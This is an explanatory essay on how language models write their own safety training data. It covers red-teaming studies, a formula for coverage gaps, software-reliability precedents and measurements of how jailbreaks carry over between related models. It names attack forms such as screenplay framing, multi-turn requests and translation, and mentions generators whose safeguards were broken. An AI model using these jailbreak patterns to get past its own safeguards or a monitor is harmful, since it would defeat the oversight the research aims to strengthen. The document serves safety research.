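# Correlated blind spots when a model family writes its own safety data

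## How language models come to write their own safety data

Synthetic safety data are prompts, responses or labels that a language model writes and a developer uses to train that model or another one to handle harmful requests. The model that writes the data and the model trained on it often belong to the same family, such as two sizes of one product line or successive releases, so they may share weaknesses. If the first model never writes about some kind of harm, the data won't train the second to handle it, even though the second may handle that kind of harm badly.

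### Pretraining, post-training and refusal

A large language model is first trained to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, its developer runs it over an enormous body of writing, much of it from the internet, and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) so that it predicts each next word or word fragment a little better. The resulting base model can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably answer questions, and may follow a question with more questions.

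Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Developers first fine-tune the model, training it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, here instructions with good answers. Reinforcement learning usually follows, in which the model produces answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and a separate preference model learns to predict their choices. Its predictions serve as the scores.

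Refusal training is the part of post-training that teaches a model how to respond to harmful requests. The developer collects such requests, pairs each with the response it wants (a refusal, a warning or a safe partial answer), and trains the model on the pairs. It also includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, so that the model does not learn to refuse everything. If the examples do not cover a kind of request, the model's response to it depends on how far the training generalises.

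### One pipeline, step by step

*Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026) describes IBM software that uses a language model to write those examples from a written policy. One of the sample policies, a mild one, sets rules for places that prohibit alcohol. A typical pipeline for such a policy runs as follows, with invented example items.

1. A person writes down the principle or the category of harm: "Do not help anyone make or buy alcoholic drinks. Questions about health, history or law are fine."
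2. The generator, a language model, writes requests that break the policy. IBM's software fills a template from the fields of the policy, shows the model a few seed examples to imitate, and throws out near-duplicates by measuring word overlap. One surviving item: "How do I turn grape juice into wine without my landlord noticing?"
3. A model, perhaps the same one, writes a good response: "I can't help with making wine, because alcohol is illegal where you live, but I can suggest some grape drinks that need no fermenting."
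4. A judge, usually a model as well, checks the pair against the policy and labels it: "Request prohibited, response acceptable, keep." Pairs that fail the check drop out, or go back for rewriting.
5. The developer trains the target model on what is left. The grape-juice request and its approved response are now one training pair among thousands.

An example can go missing at step 2, because the generator never wrote it, or at step 4, because the judge rejected it. The target model is left missing the same example either way, but a rejected example leaves a trace. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), which presents a method for training a model on its own safety responses, treats such losses as a "coverage gap". The method repairs the prompts on which self-generation failed, whereas a simpler pipeline would silently drop them.

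### From human writers to models

People wrote the early safety data. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic released a dataset of 38,961 attacks on language models with their 2022 paper, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its failures. Crowdworkers did this by talking with a model and trying to provoke harmful replies. The work is slow, and every prompt costs money.

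Earlier the same year, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, had used Gopher, a DeepMind base model with 280 billion parameters, to write the questions. They gave it the opening of a list, "List of questions to ask someone:", and let it continue until they had half a million distinct questions. The target chatbot answered each one, and a classifier flagged 18,444 of the answers (3.7%) as offensive.

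Most of the model's questions looked innocent. "If you could become invisible what would you do?" is typical of those that drew offensive replies from the chatbot. Only 2.3% of the model's questions were offensive, against 36% in an earlier set from paid human adversaries, and 37 of the 100 phrases most likely to mark an offensive reply never occurred in the human dataset. So the model found failures that people had missed, although its half a million questions gave it far more chances to do so than the 2,598 opening questions in the human set. The model's questions could also become very repetitive. When Perez and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward it for provoking offence, one version succeeded more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible".

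Perez and colleagues used Gopher models to write the test questions, answer them and judge the answers. The chatbot was Gopher with a hand-written introduction placed before the conversation, and the judge was a smaller Gopher model fine-tuned to recognise offensive replies. They acknowledged that biases from the training data limit both the generator and the classifier, and that a biased generator writes too much about some topics and groups and too little about others. To compensate, they generated many questions and used prompts aimed at particular topics. But they also listed using the same model as generator and target among the advantages that a developer has over outside attackers, because they expected "a large overlap" between the problems the target has and the problems the generator can find. Their example was a question about a specific organisation whose email address the target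 had memorised. A generator without that training data might never have produced that question. They did not measure the overlap, and the concern about blind spots in effect assumes that it is missing for some harms.

That study looked for failures but did not try to fix them. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) used model-written text for training. It replaced human labels of harmfulness with a short list of written principles, the constitution, and had a model apply them. In one of the paper's examples of the first phase, a user asks, "Can you help me hack into my neighbor's wifi?", and a helpful-only model (one that has learned to follow instructions but not to refuse) recommends an app. The researchers then ask the same model to point out what is harmful in its answer, and it replies that breaking into a network invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.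 When asked to rewrite the answer, it advises against the idea and mentions the legal trouble. The researchers repeated the critique and revision four times per prompt, each time with a principle drawn at random from sixteen, and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the original questions and rewritten answers.

In the second phase, the fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each harmful prompt, and a feedback model, the judge, picked the better one under a randomly chosen principle. A preference model trained on those choices supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers who tried to provoke harmful responses from the finished model rated it more harmless than models trained on human feedback. Bai and colleagues read samples from the largest model and found many of the earlier critiques inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions still tended to improve the answers.

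The prompts matter as much as the answers because they determine which harms the training covers. People wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts used in the first phase, and a pretrained model wrote another 140,335 by imitating examples. For reinforcement learning, the researchers added 491,142 more model-written prompts, reducing the human-written share to about 6%.

Developers began using language models to write safety data partly to save money and time. Perez and colleagues argued that the expense of human annotation limits the number and diversity of test cases. A developer who relies on human labels also needs new ones whenever the objective changes. Bai and colleagues could instead edit a principle and run the model again. They also hoped that AI systems could help supervise other AI systems as these became more capable than the people checking them.

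Such datasets have since grown much larger. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a safety classifier from the company Astroware AI that reads a user's request before a chatbot does and marks it safe or unsafe. The classifier needs only labelled prompts, without responses. Its corpus has 1,259,451 of them, about 32 times the number of attacks in the dataset from Ganguli and colleagues, all based on a constitution with 46 policy files and 2,940 subcategories. For each harmful subcategory, the generator writes forbidden requests and harmless counterparts on the same topic in similar words, so that the classifier has to learn intent rather than rely on vocabulary. The total somewhat overstates how much original material the pipeline produced, because translations make up about 62% of the training and evaluation records, automatic reformatting supplies further variants, and the generator took its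 style from real prompts in existing datasets.

The list is finely subdivided because, according to the developers, a generator given a broad instruction falls back on a few typical examples. The list's level of detail therefore limits what the corpus can cover. Harms missing from the list have to get in some other way, so Astroware AI runs a standing competition in which outsiders attack the system, and the successful attacks become training data.

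The models that translated the prompts also typically refused between 5% and 20% of the harmful ones in each language, and one refusal in Swahili passed an English-language filter and entered the corpus labelled harmless. The smaller of the two classifiers later flagged 68.5% of safe prompts in Indic languages as unsafe, against 22.1% in English on the same test. The developers blame sparse coverage of harmful examples, which the refusals reduced further. But by their own figures, harmful prompts make up 28.7% of the Indic data and only 25.4% of the Chinese, Japanese and Korean data, where the false-alarm rate was 22.5%, so something else must explain at least part of the difference.

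### Where one family can fill several roles

A pipeline has up to four places for a model: generator, response writer, judge and target. The three systems above filled them as follows.

| System | Generator | Response writer | Judge | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perez and colleagues | Gopher | None (a test, with no training) | Smaller Gopher model | Gopher with a chatbot prompt |
| Bai and colleagues | Crowdworkers and a pretrained Anthropic model | Helpful-only Anthropic model, then the fine-tuned target | Pretrained or helpful-only Anthropic model | Pretrained Anthropic model |
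| *HaloGuard 1.0* | Unnamed model for English; Qwen, GPT-OSS and Grok models for translation | None (prompts and labels only) | Unnamed model | Two small Qwen3.5 models |

Other developers split the roles on purpose. The pipeline for *SingGuard* (2026), another safety classifier, uses a model with its safeguards broken to write the harmful prompts and responses, and an aligned model to write the refusals and the harmless contrast cases. Anthropic, by contrast, says that Claude itself produces conversations, responses and rankings of responses, all of which can be used to train future Claude models. Claude produces them using the new constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, which Fortune (2026) called central to the company's training method. One family can thus occupy all four places, though Anthropic gave no figure for how much of its training data is produced this way.

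People use "family" in at least four senses. In the strictest, two models descend from the same pretraining run and differ only in what came afterwards, as Gopher and the Gopher chatbot did. More loosely, they come from the same developer, whose choices about data and policy tend to carry over from one model to the next. Models from rival developers can also share much of their training data, because everyone draws on the same public internet. And two models can share a teacher, a third model whose outputs both learned from. Models often belong to the same family in one sense but not in another. Astroware AI's classifier belongs to the Qwen family by pretraining, although a different company did its safety training. The large Qwen models that translated some of its data share at least a developer with its base model.

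Each sense gives a different reason to expect shared gaps, but none guarantees them. A generator may write well about a harm that the related target model mishandles, in which case the pipeline works as intended. Developers need to know when the harms a generator leaves out overlap with the target model's failures more than chance would produce. They also need a way to distinguish such a correlated blind spot from cases where the generator could have written the example but refused or wrote a milder one.

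## What a correlated blind spot is

Whether a generator and a target model have a correlated blind spot depends, for each type of harm, on the probability that the data contain no usable example of it and the probability that the target fails on it.

### The formula

Call one type of harm x, and call each example that the pipeline attempts a draw. A single draw yields a usable example of x with probability

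q(x) = p(x) · a(x) · l(x)

The first factor, p(x), is the probability that the generator comes up with x. The second, a(x), is the probability that it then writes the example without refusing or softening it, where softening means writing something milder or more stereotyped than requested. The third, l(x), is the probability that the judge keeps the example and labels it correctly. Each factor is conditional on the earlier steps, so multiplying them does not require the steps to be independent.

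If the draws are independent of one another, the probability that x is still missing after n of them is

U(x) = (1 − q(x))^n

A type that comes up once in 1,000 draws has a 37% chance of being absent after 1,000 draws, and a chance below 0.01% after 10,000. A type that comes up once in a million draws has a 61% chance of being absent after half a million, which is as many questions as Perez and colleagues generated with Gopher. If q(x) = 0, then U(x) = 1 for every n, so more samples don't help. When x is absent, a developer cannot tell from the data alone whether q(x) is zero or just very small. Real draws also repeat more than the formula assumes, so a large corpus may contain fewer effective draws than its size suggests.

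Now let f(x) be the probability that the target fails on x before it trains on the synthetic data. For a chatbot, failing means helping with the harmful request. Assume for the moment that training fully repairs every type of harm in the data and changes nothing else. The failure that remains on x is then f(x) · U(x). Averaged over all harm types, with common ones counting for more, it comes to

E[f · U] = E[f] · E[U] + Cov(f, U)

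E stands for the average. The product E[f] · E[U] is the failure that would remain if the generator's omissions were unrelated to the target's weaknesses. The covariance, Cov(f, U), corrects for any relation between them. It is negative when the omissions fall mostly on types the target already handles. A correlated blind spot is a positive covariance, which occurs when the target fails more than usual on the types the generator tends to omit.

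The covariance alone can mislead. Before the generator has written anything, U(x) = 1 for every type, so the covariance is zero even though the target still has all its failures. As n grows, the data come to cover every type the generator can produce, and the remaining failure falls towards a floor: the target's failures on types where q(x) = 0. A developer who keeps adding samples will therefore see steady improvement that eventually stops.

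### A worked example

Suppose there are 100 equally common harm types. The target always fails on 20 of them and never on the others, and the generator omits 20 and covers the rest. If the omissions are unrelated to the failures, on average the generator will omit 4 of the 20 types that the target fails on. The number will vary by chance, but it will be between 1 and 7 about 97% of the time.

If the overlap is instead 15, nearly four times as many failures survive the training, even though the generator omits no more types than before and the target is no worse. Adding data from a second generator that omits only 5 of those 15 types reduces the remaining failures to 5, because a type stays uncovered only if both generators omit it.

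| Case | E[f] · E[U] | Cov(f, U) | Failures left, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap at the chance level | 0.04 | 0 | 4 |
| Overlap of 15 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 15 |
| No overlap | 0.04 | −0.04 | 0 |
| Two generators, which share only 5 omissions | 0.01 | 0.04 | 5 |

The second generator could omit 40 types, twice as many as the first, and still leave 5 failures, so long as only 5 of its omissions fell among the 15. A more thorough generator that omitted only those 15 types would leave all 15 failures in place. The number of harm types a generator covers is therefore a poor guide to its value for a particular target.

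### The precedent in software reliability

The formula comes from a dispute among software engineers in the 1980s over N-version programming, which *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) traces to Chen and Avizienis. In this method, several teams separately write the same program from one specification, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority's output. If versions fail independently, two programs that each fail on one in 1,000 inputs would both fail on only one in a million.

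In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested this assumption with 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and put each program through 200 randomly generated acceptance tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

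Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For example, more than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities.

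The experiment tested versions of one small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience, and Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result might not extend to other programs. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson wrote that it tested one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that three-program systems using majority voting were still ten times as reliable on average as single programs in the experiment, although some of these systems did worse than some single programs.

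A year before Knight and Leveson's journal paper, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had explained why separate work does not produce independent failures. They imagined a whole population of programmers and defined θ(x) as the share of them whose programs would fail on input x. Later authors call this the difficulty of x. Two programs picked at random from this population both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over inputs, that gives

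E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The variance is zero if every input is equally difficult and positive otherwise. Eckhardt and Lee illustrated this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If chance picks the condition, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25. The difference arises because the coins share the condition, even though neither affects the other.

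Small departures from independence can greatly increase the number of program versions needed for a reliable majority vote. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical population of programs that fail on average on 2 inputs in 10,000. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote among 5 versions would fail with probability below one in a billion. With the variation in input difficulty that they assumed, reaching that level took 17 versions.

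Their model draws both programs from one population, which is why the extra term cannot be negative. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, gave each development method its own difficulty function. If one team works by method A and another by method B, the probability that both fail is

E[θA · θB] = E[θA] · E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

This formula applies to safety data if θA stands for the target's failures and θB for the generator's omissions. If the inputs that are hard under one method are easy under the other, the covariance is negative and the two fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Miller called this theoretically possible. In a review, Littlewood and colleagues report that Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in Knight and Leveson's data and a negative one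 in another experiment, which the reviewers consider rather contrived.

*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) is a closer match to synthetic data. It models how many faults in a single program a checking procedure will miss. Suppose the program has two equally likely faults, and the procedure misses one of them 10% of the time and the other 90% of the time, so that on average it misses half. Running it twice still misses 41%, rather than the 25% that squaring the average would give, because a fault that escaped once is probably the one the procedure usually misses. Following the first run with a different procedure that has the opposite strengths leaves 9%. Generating more data with the same model is like repeating the procedure, and changing generators is like switching to a different one.

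In their 2001 review, Littlewood and colleagues warn that using a very different method for the second of two programs can be less safe than using the first method for both, if the second method is much worse overall. For synthetic data, this danger arises mainly when the budget is fixed, because each sample from a weak generator then replaces one from a strong generator. Diversity may also decrease over time. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* models versions that become more reliable through debugging but possibly more alike. Two generators could likewise become more alike if a developer corrects both with the same set of known attacks.

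The analogy is weakest because two versions of a program do the same job, whereas a generator writes requests and a target answers them. Even when one model plays both parts, its omissions as generator and its failures as target are different functions. Their covariance is not mathematically guaranteed to be positive, so a claim that it is positive needs evidence.

Knight and Leveson left open why the programmers made the same mistakes. Some parts of the problem may have been hard for anyone, or the programmers may have shared typical human misconceptions. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* points to shared training, a shared programming language and shared reference material. For safety data, the remedy depends on the cause. If the public internet barely mentions some harm, every developer's model may omit it, and switching generators will do little. If the omission comes from one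 developer's choice of training data, another developer's generator may cover the missing harm.

### Producing an example and recognising one

U(x) rises when any of the three factors in q(x) is low, but the remedy depends on which factor is low. Suppose two harm types each come up in one draw in 1,000. For the first, p(x) = 0.001 and the other factors are 1, so the generator rarely comes up with this harm but writes it well when it does. For the second, p(x) = 0.5 and a(x) = 0.002, so the generator often comes up with the harm but nearly always refuses to write it. A helpful-only generator could make examples of the second type up to 500 times as common, but it wouldn't help with the first. Only the first is a blind spot in the narrow sense, though both contribute to the covariance.

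To help tell these causes apart, a developer who suspects a gap can ask the generator for the harm by name. If good examples appear, the problem was in p(x), and adding the harm to the list of categories fixes it. Refusals or mild examples point to a(x). If the generator writes good examples but they disappear before training, the problem is in the judge.

A model can often recognise something it would not have produced unprompted, just as a person who could not list every country in Africa would know most of the names on sight. A low p(x) therefore does not imply a low l(x). But when the judge fails to recognise a harm, asking the generator for more examples of it does not help, because the judge will discard them or label them harmless.

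The problem becomes circular when a classifier trains on its own decisions. For example, one model writes prompts, a second completes them, a classifier picks out the harmful completions, and the developer trains the classifier on those completions. The classifier already labels all of these examples as harmful. The completions it wrongly passed as safe never enter the training set as corrections, so it repeats the mistake. People could check its labels, but if they have to read every example, the developer loses much of the saving from automation.

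Training a separate target on the judge's output is less circular, since the target can still learn whatever the judge gets right. But the same problem arises if the judge is closely related to the target. A target may help with a harmful request because it does not recognise the harm, and a judge with the same weakness will mislabel the example that would have corrected the target. In that case l(x) is low exactly where f(x) is high, so the covariance is positive even if the generator covers every case.

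Measuring f(x) has the same difficulty. If a related model grades the target's answers, it may count shared mistakes as successes, and the measured failure rate will be lowest where the blind spot is worst. Knight and Leveson acknowledged that all 27 programs and the reference program could in principle have contained the same undetected fault. Such a fault would only have strengthened their conclusion, but it could mislead a developer who wants to know whether a target is safe. That developer needs a standard from outside the family.

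A panel of judges helps only if most of its members are usually right about the harm in question. Eckhardt and Lee showed that when more than half the population of program versions fails on an input, adding versions makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If 60% of available judges would mislabel a type of request and the developer picks judges at random, a single judge is wrong 60% of the time, a majority vote of three judges about 65%, and a majority vote of five about 68%.

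### Harm types and attack forms

So far x has stood for a type of harm, such as credit-card fraud. A harm-type blind spot is then a harm that nobody listed and the generator did not add. In an attack-form blind spot, the safety data covers a harm but misses a way of asking for it. For example, the corpus may contain hundreds of plainly worded English requests for help with credit-card fraud but none that put the request in a screenplay, spread it over ten messages or write it in Swahili.

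The formula gives different answers depending on which of these x represents. If x is a harm, the plain English requests bring U(x) for credit-card fraud close to zero, and the failure counts as repaired even if the target still helps when the question comes in a screenplay. If x is a pair of a harm and a form, 100 harms and 50 forms make 5,000 pairs to cover, and the screenplay version counts as unrepaired although the plain examples may have fixed it too. The first choice overstates how much has been repaired and the second probably understates it, by amounts that depend on how well training carries over from one form to another. A claim that a generator "covers" a harm means little unless it specifies the forms.

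Missing attack forms are easier to fill in mechanically than missing harms. Once somebody has identified a form, software can translate or rewrite every harm in the corpus into it, without a model having to generate new kinds of harm. Somebody has to notice an unlisted harm before it can be added. The two gaps can still overlap, since a generator may write a harm only in its most obvious form.

### Three hard cases

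The first is the Swahili refusal that entered HaloGuard's corpus labelled "harmless". The translation model refused (a low a(x)), and the filter then failed to recognise the refusal. As a result, the corpus lacks an attack form, a particular harm in Swahili, though counting entries would not have revealed the gap. The harm was on the list and the original prompt existed, so this is not a harm-type blind spot and p(x) was not the problem.

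Suppose a developer asks the generator to write requests that might come from someone who wants to stalk a former partner. The generator writes, "How can I find out whether my ex is seeing someone new?" The judge sees the category name next to the question and accepts it as an example of stalking. The target learns to refuse a mild question, and may still help with a request to hide a tracking device in a car. The data are labeled as covering stalking, but they don't cover it under the definition of a usable example. The generator caused this gap by softening the request, and the judge made it worse by accepting the result. Estimates of U(x) that rely on category labels will miss such gaps, so somebody has to read a sample of the data.

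The last case depends on the developer's list of harms. A man asks for a pleasant weekly timetable for his elderly father, arranged so that his sister never sees the father alone before he signs a new will. If the list includes isolating vulnerable people, this is an unfamiliar form of a listed harm. If it covers only violence, theft and fraud, this may be a harm that nobody listed. One way to find out what is missing is to add the harm to the generator's instructions without mentioning timetables. If the generator then writes a variety of such requests, only the category was missing. If it writes only blunt ones, such as "How do I stop my father from seeing my sister?", the form is missing as well.

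### The argument, premise by premise

The case against letting a model family write its own safety data has three premises. Any one of them can be false while the others are true, and different evidence bears on each.

The first premise is that related models omit the same things. If they didn't, a developer could fill the gaps by pooling data from two members of the family. The premise is plausible where the models learned from the same text, but differences in size, prompting or post-training could change what each one writes. A developer can test it by giving two related models and an unrelated one the same instructions, taking the same number of samples from each, and comparing which harm types are missing. If the related pair shares no more omissions than the unrelated pairs do, the premise is false for those models. Finding that related models get the same questions wrong would be weaker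 evidence, because the questions a model gets wrong may not match what it omits when writing.

The second premise, that the target fails on what the generator omits, concerns the covariance itself. A common cause could make the covariance positive. If the pretraining text rarely discusses some form of abuse, the generator may seldom write about it and the target may not recognise it. A common cause can also make the covariance negative. A model that knows too little chemistry to write a realistic request about some obscure compound may also know too little to give harmful help with it, in which case the generator omits the harm but the target does not fail on it in any way that matters. A cautious target might also refuse requests because they look unfamiliar.

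To test this, the developer needs prompts from outside the family, such as ones written by people or taken from records of real misuse. The developer runs them on the target before training and compares its failure rate on omitted types with its rate on covered ones. In the worked example with an overlap of 15, the target fails on 15 of the 20 omitted types (75%) and on 5 of the 80 covered types (about 6%). Equal rates would refute the premise and leave only the overlap of 4 expected by chance. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that experiments cannot justify an assumption of independence for software that must almost never fail. Similarly, this test may miss harms so rare that no affordable test set contains them.

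The third premise is that training does not generalise to what the data omit. The formula assumes no generalisation at all, which is surely too strong, because training on several kinds of fraud may well teach a model to refuse another kind. Let g(x) be the share of the target's failure on an omitted type that training on the other types fixes. The remaining failure is then E[f · U · (1 − g)]. If g is 0.6 for every omitted type, the 15 uncovered failures in the example fall to the equivalent of 6.

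The formula is also too generous because it counts a type as repaired once the data contain a single usable example. If the target needs 50 examples, U(x) must be the probability of getting fewer than 50, which is higher than the probability of getting none. Types that the generator writes only occasionally would then count as gaps too.

The direct test of generalisation is to remove one harm type from the data, train the target, and compare it with a copy trained on the full set. If both do equally well on new examples of the missing type, the omission did not hurt performance on that type. One such result would not show that the same holds for every type, because a developer can only remove a harm that somebody has already thought of, and such harms may lie closer to the rest of the training data than the ones the whole model family has missed.

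## How often related models fail on the same inputs

The first premise is that related models omit the same things. Most of the evidence on this comes from comparing which test questions models answer wrongly and which jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a safety-tuned model do something it should refuse) work on them. This evidence is indirect because neither comparison involves writing safety data, but it shows how closely shared weaknesses correlate with shared ancestry, and how many weaknesses unrelated models have in common.

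### Jailbreaks and pretraining runs

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, separated the effect of a shared pretraining run from that of shared data. They started from DataDecide, a public collection of base models trained on 25 data recipes, each a body of text with its own rules for filtering and mixing. For each recipe, DataDecide includes three 1-billion-parameter models whose pretraining differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the training text.

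The researchers gave each of these 75 base models the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, producing 150 models. They then collected 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 prompts that wrap a harmful request in a jailbreak. The WildGuard classifier labelled each response as a refusal or not. If a model refuses 15 times out of 20, its non-refusal rate on that prompt is 0.25. A model's rates on all the prompts make up its profile, and the researchers correlated the profiles of every pair of models.

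Twenty responses give only a rough estimate of each rate, so even two identical models would correlate at less than 1. To correct for this, Chang and colleagues measured how well each model agrees with itself. They correlated the rates from its odd-numbered responses with those from its even-numbered ones, then scaled the result up, because 20 responses give a steadier estimate than 10. This is the model's reliability, ρ. If models a and b have a raw correlation r, their corrected correlation is

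r / √(ρa · ρb)

For one recipe, models built on the same base model had an average raw correlation of 0.930 and reliabilities of about 0.945, so the correlation corrected for reliability is 0.930 / 0.945 = 0.984. The table below gives the averages over all recipes. Its last column shows what share of the prompts that got past one model at least nine times in ten also got past the other at least that often.

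| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | Correlation without template and request effects | Reliable jailbreaks that carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run | 0.984 | 0.946 | 75.0% |
| The same data, in separate runs | 0.811 | 0.421 | 60.9% |
| Neither run nor data | 0.779 | 0.365 | 58.7% |

A separate pretraining run lowered the corrected correlation by 0.173, and different data lowered it by only another 0.032. The order was the same for all 25 recipes. In tests of one recipe with models of 150 million and 300 million parameters, the drops between runs were slightly larger.

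Reusing the seed did little to restore the similarity. The researchers pretrained one base model twice more from its original seed, and models from these three runs correlated at 0.844, not far above the 0.814 for different seeds on the same recipe. Tiny variations in how the processors carry out the arithmetic are apparently enough to change the course of training. The closest pairs share one particular set of trained parameters.

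On this evidence, which jailbreaks work on a model depends much more on its training run than on its data. Of 91 attack templates, the same one worked best on both models in 67% of pairs from the same run, but in only 27% of pairs from separate runs on the same data. If gaps in what models write follow the same pattern, a generator built on the target's own base model would share many more gaps with the target than a generator from a new run, even one on identical data. That is a guess, because the models in this experiment only answered prompts.

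Models that shared neither a run nor data still correlated at 0.779, so one model's profile accounts for about 61% of the variation in the other's. Much of the overlap is difficulty in Eckhardt and Lee's sense, because some templates get past nearly every model and some requests are refused by nearly every model. On 1,212 of the prompts, which combine the 91 templates with 300 requests, the researchers estimated the strength of each template and the difficulty of each request, and subtracted both. The correlation between models with nothing in common then fell from 0.741 to 0.365, while models from the same run still correlated at 0.946. Changing generators would do less to reduce the overlap that comes from shared difficulty.

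Even the least related of these models had the same architecture and safety training. The researchers also compared them with an outside model, OLMo 2 1B from the Allen Institute for AI, whose post-training they had imitated. The average correlation between the 150 models and OLMo 2 1B was 0.636.

### When the safety data changes

All 150 models learned to refuse from the same public safety data, part of a post-training recipe called Tülu 3. To test whether the result depended on this data, Chang and colleagues retrained the three base models of one recipe, replacing the 110,800 safety examples with the same number from other public collections. Models from the same run again correlated more closely than models from separate runs. The difference in correlation was 0.178, compared with 0.175 with the original data.

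The researchers then compared pairs of models in which each model was trained on a different one of the two sets of safety data. Jailbreak success correlated at 0.558 for pairs built on the same base model and at 0.470 for pairs from separate pretraining runs. The researchers had predicted a correlation above 0.811 for the same-base pairs. Changing the safety data altered which jailbreaks worked more than changing the pretraining run had, so they limit their conclusion about ancestry to models with the same post-training.

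Nearly all the lost similarity was on 2,000 prompts from the WildJailbreak collection. The same-base pairs correlated at 0.390 on these prompts and at 0.821 on the other 1,212. The original safety data included training examples from WildJailbreak and the replacement did not, so the models' weaknesses may have changed because the data covered different attacks. If so, safety data can override much of what a model inherits, but this is beneficial only when the data have no serious gaps. By WildGuard's labels, the models trained without the WildJailbreak examples gave in to jailbreaks about half as often as the others (0.25 against 0.49), although the researchers had expected them to do so more often. Removing one style of attack from the training data does not necessarily weaken a model if good examples of other kinds replace it.

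WildGuard, which labelled the responses, missed many refusals. It put the average non-refusal rate at 0.528, and a human audit lowered this to 0.278. If it made the same mistake on near-identical responses from two related models, it would exaggerate their similarity. Two authors therefore labelled 1,200 responses from four models without knowing which model had written each one. By their labels, the correlation was still 0.156 higher between models from the same run than between models from separate runs (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294). WildGuard's labels of the same responses gave a difference of 0.203. It is even less certain whether these findings hold for commercial models, which have far more than 1 billion parameters and go through more varied post-training.

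### Wrong answers that models share

Studies of multiple-choice tests include larger models, but they measure mistakes in knowledge and reasoning instead of refusals. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. For each pair of models, it measured how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong. On Helm, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, they agreed 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% by chance.

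This measure does not reflect how often both models are wrong. Two models could rarely fail on the same input and still give the same wrong answer whenever they do. The measure therefore does not estimate the covariance between one model's omissions and another's failures, though it is useful for predicting when one model will accept another's mistakes.

In a regression, having the same developer raised agreement between two models by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face questions and 2.2 points on Helm. Sharing an architecture added 7.6 points on the Hugging Face questions, but Helm lacks the information to test this. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreement was about 5 points higher on the Hugging Face questions and 13.5 points higher on Helm. Ancestry therefore mattered more than accuracy on Hugging Face, and less on Helm, but both effects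 were small compared with the baseline agreement. On Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

Public information about which models are related may also be incomplete. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra-X-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two models.

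Some agreement comes from a test's questions and format. A question may have one wrong option that attracts almost any model. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by checking how often other models choose the same option. This correction would also help a developer choose a generator by its measured difference from the target. Models may also favour certain answer letters. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Beyond overall skill, the largest pattern was this preference, which stayed with the letters when Ali rotated the options. The pattern depended on a single small model, Llama-3.2-1B, so it probably does not explain agreement across hundreds of models, but it shows that a test's format can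 produce errors that look like a shared gap in knowledge.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure that allows for accuracy as well as for the choice of wrong answer. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure asks how far their agreement exceeds that of two independent models with the same accuracies:

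κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each get 80 of 100 four-option questions right. If they were independent, both would be right on 64 questions and both wrong on 4, and they would pick the same wrong option on a third of those 4. The expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.013, or about 0.653. Now suppose both are right on 72 questions and both wrong on 12, and they pick the same wrong option on 9 of the 12. The observed agreement is 0.72 + 0.09 = 0.81, and κ is (0.81 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.45. A κ of 0 would mean that the models agree no more often than independent models would, and 1 would mean that they always agree. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, so a slight preference counts for less than a strong one.

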